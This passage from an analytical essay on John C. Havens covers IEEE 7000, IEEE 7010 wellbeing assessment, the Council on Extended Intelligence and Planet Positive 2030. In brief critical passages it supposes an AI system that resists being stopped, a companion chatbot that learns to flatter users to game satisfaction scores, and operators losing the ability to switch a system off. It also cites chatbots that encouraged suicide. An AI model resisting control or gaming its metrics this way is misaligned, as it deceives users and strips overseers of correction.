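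Many of these answers concerned privacy without naming it. People wanted control over their health records, security, or the chance to stay anonymous. A values specialist, whom the standard calls a Value Lead, spent several days sorting the answers into fourteen groups and put these three concerns under privacy. The Value Lead then consults the law and the philosophical literature to add what the participants missed, such as the right under European data protection law to move one's data elsewhere. Managers rank the groups and must consider law and human rights as well as their own preferences. In the fashion shop, that would move privacy back up the list even though the customers had put it second.

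The team then breaks each group down into particular qualities and writes requirements for each. One quality of privacy is informed consent. Spiekermann and Winkler's sample requirement is that users can consent easily, with information that is "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople". They recommend adding a threshold so that the requirement can be tested. A team might require that nine out of ten patients in a trial can tell an interviewer afterwards who will receive their records.

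Finally, engineers ask what could stop the requirement from being met. One threat is a consent form that covers half the screen until the patient agrees. A remedy would be a "no" button as prominent as the "yes". The team numbers every step and records it in a Value Register, so an auditor can trace the button back through informed consent to privacy and the people who raised it.

This is much more specific than a principle that AI should respect privacy. The weak point is the consultation. In their 2022 article, Spiekermann and Winkler mention that innovation management students listed the values for a Viennese telemedicine start-up, which appears to be the same one. If so, the register, however complete, rests on students' guesses about what worried elderly and uninsured patients.

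### Does the standard answer the critics?

Havens wanted certification from the beginning. In the In Compliance article *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into the Design Process*, he compares it to the American Dental Association's mark on toothpaste, and expects people to choose a voice assistant because an accredited body has certified it as trustworthy. The comparison overstates what an IEEE 7000 audit shows. The dental association wants evidence that the toothpaste works, while an IEEE 7000 auditor checks that a company consulted people, ranked their values and followed them through. A company could pass and still make a poor product. The standard gives no specific guidance on designing an algorithm to be fair or private.

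The method handles business models better than most guidelines do, because the team does its ethical work while the product's purpose is still undecided. Spiekermann and Winkler advised the telemedicine company to become a network where doctors help one another with difficult cases, since having doctors rate each other could lead to rivalry and dishonesty. The chief executive preferred a referral desk open to every patient, rich or poor. Both plans had an ethical case, and the choice between them concerned the business itself, but it was still the chief executive's decision. The method also tells managers to drop a product they cannot justify, but nobody outside the company can make them do so, and the 2022 article acknowledges that managers are reluctant to change course once a product's purpose is fixed.

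The effort required may also put companies off. The technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that the method meant an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, but that he would "definitely use it again". This is encouraging, but it is one man's opinion, and he was speaking to one of the method's inventors.

Use of any IEEE standard is "wholly voluntary", according to the front matter, unless a contract or a law requires it. IEEE 7000 moved closer to being required in November 2022, when the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it, which makes it easier for national regulators to cite. IEEE still lists it as active. More recent evidence is mostly about availability. In 2025, IEEE announced that an international exchange for AI standards had included over a hundred of its standards, though this doesn't show whether anybody has followed them. IEEE also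 announced that it had given expert advice as Indonesia adopted Asia's first regulation on age-appropriate design for children. The Indonesian case shows that a government will listen to IEEE on digital ethics, but IEEE's standard for children's services, 2089, is not part of the 7000 series. Several years after publication, the best evidence that companies can use IEEE 7000 is still the handful of case studies from Vienna.

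### The Council on Extended Intelligence

While the second draft was out for comment, Havens also became executive director of the Council on Extended Intelligence, which IEEE and the MIT Media Lab launched in June 2018 with about fifty members. He had met Joi Ito, then the Media Lab's director, at an Aspen Institute round table on AI. Ito (2018), in *Embracing a Future with Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, recalls his surprise at hearing someone from IEEE, which he associated with practical engineering standards, argue for ethics "in such a nuanced and inclusive way". The two soon began drafting plans for the council.

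"Extended intelligence" was Ito's alternative to "artificial intelligence". He thought the older term set people against machines, and he said in WIRED's *A Plea for AI That Serves Humanity* that it was more accurate to think of machines "augmenting our collective intelligence". The council planned teaching materials on the idea, a model data policy that governments could adapt to give people control of their digital identity, and a template for measuring prosperity by wellbeing instead of growth alone.

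The last two had been Havens's causes since *Hacking H(app)iness*, but according to the Council on Extended Intelligence's website, its priorities came from Karachalios's submission to the OECD conference in 2017. The two men evidently agreed on a good deal, which may be why Karachalios had been receptive to Havens.

The council's members included the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Kate Raworth, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang, and Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet. The council published a report, *The Case for Extended Intelligence*, which proposed that people should control their "digital twins", data that represent their identity and values. In it, IEEE promised three practical programmes during 2019 and a follow-up report at the end of that year.

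In September 2019, Ito resigned from MIT over his and the Media Lab's financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The MIT Media Lab's *Council on Extended Intelligence* page now lists him as a past member. The council lost its co-founder at MIT, though there is no direct evidence that his departure ended its work. The follow-up report could not be found, and the council's website still describes the 2019 programmes as plans.

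## What has he argued about AI since 2016, and how did his work turn to sustainability?

Havens spent most of his time at IEEE organising other people's work, so his interviews and essays are a better guide to his own opinions than the documents he helped produce. One of the fullest interviews is from April 2017, four months after the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*. Conn (2017), in *John C. Havens Interview*, asked him about eight of the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 goals for the field. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, had published the list earlier that year.

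Havens liked the list but kept asking for more detail. He agreed, for example, that researchers should build a culture of cooperation and trust, but asked what anyone should do next to build one. An engineer had complained to him about an ethics form that asked whether his robot could have a military use. The engineer had to answer yes, but he would have had to give the same answer for a shovel. Havens thought the question was well meant but badly worded, and that ethicists and engineers should begin by telling each other what they needed to know.

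### Safety and responsibility

Havens wanted "safety" to mean more than avoiding physical injury. He said everyone wants a self-driving car not to run people over, but he would also choose one car over another if he had proof that it didn't collect data on his face, eyes and body. He also included mental health. Facebook posts can be depressing at the wrong moment, and he worried about people reading them in a virtual reality headset.

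These harms are real, but they need different kinds of evidence. A crash test can quickly show how well a car protects its passengers, but it may take years to find out how a news feed affects someone's mood. A buyer would learn very little from a single safety certificate covering both unless it listed them separately.

His favourite phrase came from the sixth principle, that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". Havens called verification critical, because two people who disagree about what "safe" means can still use the same checklist to see what is missing. He would have cut "where applicable and feasible", since any company could use those words as an excuse. The operator of an underwater system, for instance, might say it was too hard to reach. The words do leave a loophole, but nobody can yet verify everything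 that matters about a system that learned its behaviour from data, and companies tend to ignore rules they can't meet. It might work better to make companies list the properties they haven't verified and explain why.

The ninth principle gives the "designers and builders" of advanced AI a responsibility for its moral consequences. Havens wanted to add the organisations that employ them. He said engineers often receive a blueprint and a deadline tied to quarterly results, and those with moral objections can only blow the whistle or quit. Conn mentioned the Manhattan Project, where some people did not know what they were working on. Havens replied that pleading the engineers' ignorance was "a cop-out", because the company had chosen not to tell them.

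### Human control and superintelligence

When Conn raised the principle that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI, Havens answered "Yes." She pointed out that some aircraft systems fly better than some pilots, so letting a pilot take over could make a flight more dangerous. He replied that humans should stay in the loop until systems could show that leaving humans out was beneficial "more often than not". He probably didn't mean this literally, since it would be a very low standard for an aircraft.

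He then described a serious weakness in his own position. He said the most dangerous arrangement is a person watching a system that works 99 percent of the time. Nothing may go wrong for six hours or six weeks, and then the person has to notice and act at once. His remedy was continued training, which can maintain a pilot's skill but does less for attention. Pilots also get less real practice as the automation improves, and the human in the loop may end up blamed for failures they had very little control over.

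All this assumes that the machine gives up control when somebody asks. Havens didn't discuss a system that resists, which is a central worry about superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost everything). Under the last Asilomar principle, nobody should develop superintelligence unless it serves "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefits everyone, not just one country or company. He asked whose ideals those were, and pointed out that governments will put their own people first. He also wanted a definition of superintelligence, because he thought the term usually implied sentience. But a system could outthink people without feeling anything, and people would still need to know whether they could stop it.

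Havens suggested relying on established human rights, since people can point to actual United Nations rules even if they disagree with them. A year earlier, in *Heartificial Intelligence*, he had shown how little the Universal Declaration would help a programmer. The two views are compatible, because a shared text can give people something definite to argue about even if it doesn't specify what code to write.

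Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reports that a public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Havens could have raised his old objection again by asking how strong the buy-in and how broad the consensus would have to be. No report was found that names him as a signatory, but he may have signed.

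### Measuring benefit

Havens's central proposal is to judge AI by its effect on people's wellbeing and not by economic output alone. GDP measures what an economy produces, so an app that keeps a teenager awake all night can add to it through advertising, with no deduction for the lost sleep. He told Conn that as long as GDP drives most of what companies make, the principle that AI should benefit as many people as possible is "purely aspirational".

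He suggested starting with existing measures, such as the OECD's Better Life Index, which compares countries on things like health, housing and life satisfaction as well as income. A developer might choose ten such measures and commit to improving them. If all ten improved, the developer could use them to explain what it meant by benefit.

IEEE turned this idea into a standard, IEEE 7010. Havens was the founding chair of its working group, according to his biography in *IEEE Knowledge Cafe* (2022), the programme for a session at ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. IEEE SA's official record, *IEEE Recommended Practice for Assessing the Impact of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2020), names Laura Musikanski of the Happiness Alliance as chair and dates IEEE's approval to 5 March 2020 and publication to 1 May. As a "recommended practice", IEEE 7010 sets out what a company should do,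 whereas a full standard sets out what it must do and a guide what it can do.

*IEEE 7010*, a 2020 paper that Havens co-wrote with Schiff, Ayesh and others, describes the method as five activities. The paper gives a sample set of indicators for autonomous vehicles and uses an imaginary driverless taxi service in one city to show how the activities fit together.

The company first asks what the system is, what need it meets, who will use it (including unintended users), who else it will affect, and what good or harm it is likely to do. It then interviews those people. For the taxis, the interviews would include blind passengers, cyclists and the drivers who might lose their jobs.

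Next, the company builds a "dashboard" of wellbeing indicators. IEEE 7010 offers examples in twelve domains: emotions, life satisfaction, mental wellbeing, health, work, education, community, culture, economy, government, human settlements and the environment. The company might choose road injuries for health, drivers' earnings for work and older residents' contact with friends for community. It records where each indicator came from and why it fits. It notes any changes, since a measure designed for a whole country may need adapting to a single city.

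The third activity is collecting data, starting before anyone uses the product and including similar people who won't use it. Suppose older residents rate their social lives at 6.0 out of 10 before the taxis arrive and 6.8 a year later, while in a similar city without the taxis the rating goes from 6.1 to 6.6. The first city improved by 0.8 points, but 0.5 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the taxis' likely contribution is 0.3 points.

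In the fourth activity, the company uses the results to improve the service. If older people are still staying at home because they can't use the app, it might add a telephone line. In the fifth, the company repeats the process, correcting the indicators as well as the taxis.

### What the indicators can miss

Even the 0.3 might be due to a new bus route that opened the same year. Schiff and colleagues accept that it is hard to tie changes in wellbeing to a particular product, but argue that companies should improve the method rather than abandon it. That is reasonable for a taxi service, because plenty of cities don't have one yet and can serve as a comparison. A chatbot available everywhere is harder to assess, because the people who avoid it probably differ from its users in other ways.

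Companies can also game the results, because under IEEE 7010 the company chooses the indicators, collects the data and decides how to act on it. It could leave out the drivers' earnings and still report rising scores. A companion chatbot trained to increase its users' reported satisfaction might learn to flatter them while they gradually stopped seeing their friends. Measuring how often users see friends would help, as would having someone outside the company choose the indicators.

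Schiff and colleagues mention physiological data and facial expressions as possible sources for an assessment, and warn that both are sensitive. Using them would also conflict with Havens's views on privacy, since he told Conn he didn't want his car to collect much the same data. The taxi company could avoid the problem by sending questionnaires, though it would then depend on people replying.

A more basic limit is that wellbeing indicators don't show whether a system will stay under human control. An AI system could improve health and incomes while its operators gradually lost the ability to correct it or switch it off. They would have to test directly whether they still had that ability, preferably before people came to depend on the system.

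IEEE 7010 was too new in 2020 for Schiff and colleagues to report any case studies. They hoped governments would use it when awarding grants and universities would teach it.

### Planet Positive 2030

Havens's move to sustainability had some continuity with IEEE 7010, which already counted a thriving natural environment as part of wellbeing. He changed jobs between December 2021, when a university notice still listed him as executive director of the ethics programme, and 2 June 2022, when ITU listed him as lead of the IEEE Standards Association's sustainability practice and described the ethics post as a previous one. IEEE SA's slide set *Imagine The Future We Can Build Together* (April 2024) lists him as staff lead of the Planet Positive 2030 programme. By November he was its global director.

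The programme began as a campaign with two goals that its organisers called "impossible", according to IEEE Region 6's *Planet Positive 2030*, an early appeal for members. They wanted to halve greenhouse gas emissions from their 2005 level by 2030 while restoring ecosystems, and to identify the technology needed. Global emissions have risen since 2005, so to meet the first goal the world would now have to cut them by more than half in about four years.

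The main product so far is a long compendium, IEEE SA's *Strong Sustainability by Design*. Its organisers published a draft in June 2023 and the first printed edition in November 2024. At least 170 people from about thirty countries contributed, and Maike Luiken, the programme's chair, was editor in chief. The compendium presents the 2030 goal as a scenario to get readers involved, and takes Aristotle's idea of *eudaimonia* from *Ethically Aligned Design*.

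"Strong sustainability" is a term from economics for the view that manufactured things cannot replace everything nature provides. In the compendium's words, "We need Nature. Nature doesn't need us." Suppose a town wants to drain a marsh that filters its water and protects it from floods. On a weaker view of sustainability, the town may do so if it builds a treatment plant and a flood wall of equal value. On the strong view, it should almost never make that swap, because the plant and the wall cannot do everything the marsh does, and a species that dies out with the marsh won't come back.

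According to its disclaimer, the compendium is neither an IEEE standard nor an official IEEE position, so it does not bind engineers. As with *Ethically Aligned Design*, any binding requirements have to come from the standards that follow it. IEEE SA's *Our Work / Related Standards Development* lists four projects in the resulting 7800 series. P7800 covers sustainability in professional practice, P7801 covers shared technical knowledge, P7802 covers measuring and verifying cuts in greenhouse gases, and P7803 covers sustainable cities.

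P7802 shares a difficulty with IEEE 7010. To verify that a project cut emissions, someone must estimate what emissions would have been without the project. This is easier than measuring happiness because emissions are physical quantities.

Progress is again slow. The P7800 group, which Luiken chairs, was still dividing up chapters and annexes in January 2026, as IEEE SA's *Agenda P7800 Working Group Meeting 48* (2026) shows. Havens and Luiken have also tried to build local groups, starting in Miami. For 2026 they planned events in China, India, Europe and Latin America, according to IEEE's notice for the programme's end-of-year meeting.

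### Chatbots, work and "relationality"

Havens kept writing about AI in the new job. In a February 2024 essay for Sustainable Brands, he argued that AI's designers value the rational and neglect the "relational", meaning what happens between people when they are together. He drew on Sabelo Mhlambi, a scholar of AI and Ubuntu ethics who sees accepting other people as part of being a person.

He gave the example of ten employees presenting the same two-page report. Each would choose different words, smile at different moments and reach the audience differently. He thought managers were wrong to assume that staff who feared AI simply didn't understand it. He also thought that teaching staff to use the latest version of ChatGPT would not be enough, and that managers needed to learn how to care for people.

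Anxious employees would probably welcome that, but it doesn't protect their jobs. If a client only wants the two pages summarised, the employer may decide that one machine summary is enough, however different the ten presentations would have been. Havens argues that people have worth apart from their productivity. But wages depend on what somebody will pay for, so workers who lose their wages need income as well as recognition. The essay doesn't discuss where that income would come from.

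He also called chatbots and robots with humanlike features "deceptive by design", because users are likely to credit them with human qualities. This goes too far, since people also treat objects without such features as human, for example by naming their cars. A friendly tone doesn't deceive users in the way that a chatbot's claim to have had a happy childhood does. He is more persuasive when he criticizes designers who ignore what they know of other cultures and then call the results "unintentional harms". A company that knows a robot's gesture is offensive in one country, but sells the robot there unchanged, can hardly claim to be surprised when people are offended.

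### Naming the application and counting the water

Havens's most practical recent advice is to stop using "AI" as a name for everything. He gave it on the podcast of the G20 Interfaith Forum, which brings religious groups into policy debates. In *Faith, AI, and the Planet*, an undated account of the conversation, Wadsworth reports that Havens had formally worked on sustainability for about four years, which suggests a date of 2026. The Forum also listed him as a speaker for a separate webinar on 9 July 2026 (G20 Interfaith Forum, *AI and The Planet*, 2026).

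On the podcast, Havens recalled hearing a speaker describe an AI tool that had helped rescue 150 women and children from sex traffickers. He asked what kind of AI it was and learned that it was deep learning, which is good at finding patterns in photographs, and that it could run on two laptops. He contrasted this with generative AI and large language models, which depend on enormous data centres. He said some of these centres draw drinking water in places where nobody has measured how much the local aquifer holds, while people nearby pay the electricity bills.

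His contrast between deep learning and large language models is useful but inaccurate, because large language models are also a form of deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. A photograph classifier and a chatbot differ in what they produce, and usually in their size and number of users. Small language models also run on laptops, while a government that searched every street camera in a country for faces would need a data centre. The rescue tool may also have needed more computing than two laptops provide, because its makers may have trained it on much bigger machines.

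Someone deciding whether a system is worth the resources it uses would need to know not only the technique but also the size of the model, the computing used to train it, the number of requests it handles and how its data centre is cooled. Havens's other question, "how much water is nearby?", is better because the same demand can be harmless in one place and ruinous in another. A data centre that takes a million litres a day would hardly affect a large lake, but it would steadily lower the water level in an aquifer that gains only half a million litres a day from rain.

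He made a more political argument in Imagining the Digital Future's *Heart & Soul*, a chapter of a 2026 report from Elon University. He wrote that companies and investors promote generative AI largely for the money it brings to a very small group, and that they often build data centres without the agreement of nearby residents. He defended public calls for a moratorium on the largest centres, which he saw as an attempt to redefine progress rather than halt it. This is the closest he has come in his recent writing to supporting a pause, and it concerns the construction of data centres rather than the capabilities of AI systems.

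Havens may be right about the investors' motives, but he says little about the benefits to users, such as getting a chatbot's help to understand a letter from the tax office. Heavy use doesn't prove that people are better off, though, and he cites chatbots sold as companions that have harmed users' mental health and encouraged suicide. He wants companies to base their performance targets for AI on human and planetary flourishing. This returns to the idea behind IEEE 7010 and has the same problems with gaming and attribution.

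His view on collecting personal data does seem to have changed. In 2013 he wanted phones to record people's movements, pulse and tone of voice to help them learn what made them happy. On the podcast he spoke admiringly of a Māori practice of leaving recording devices, even a pencil, outside sacred places so people can be fully present with one another. He now argues that including people doesn't require extracting information from them.

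Havens went to college intending to become a minister, and he credits his religious training with shaping his approach to sustainability. If a loving creator made the living world, he reasons, people should care for it and not just use it. He would therefore first ask what the planet and its people need to flourish, and only then whether AI is the right tool. He objects to starting with the question of how AI can help the planet.

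Putting the planet first doesn't settle what to do when needs conflict, such as when a hospital's diagnostic system depends on a data centre in a dry region. Strong sustainability gives a more usable rule. The data centre could use water that the next winter's rain will replace, but it would have to move or cool its machines another way before it used up an aquifer that takes thousands of years to refill.
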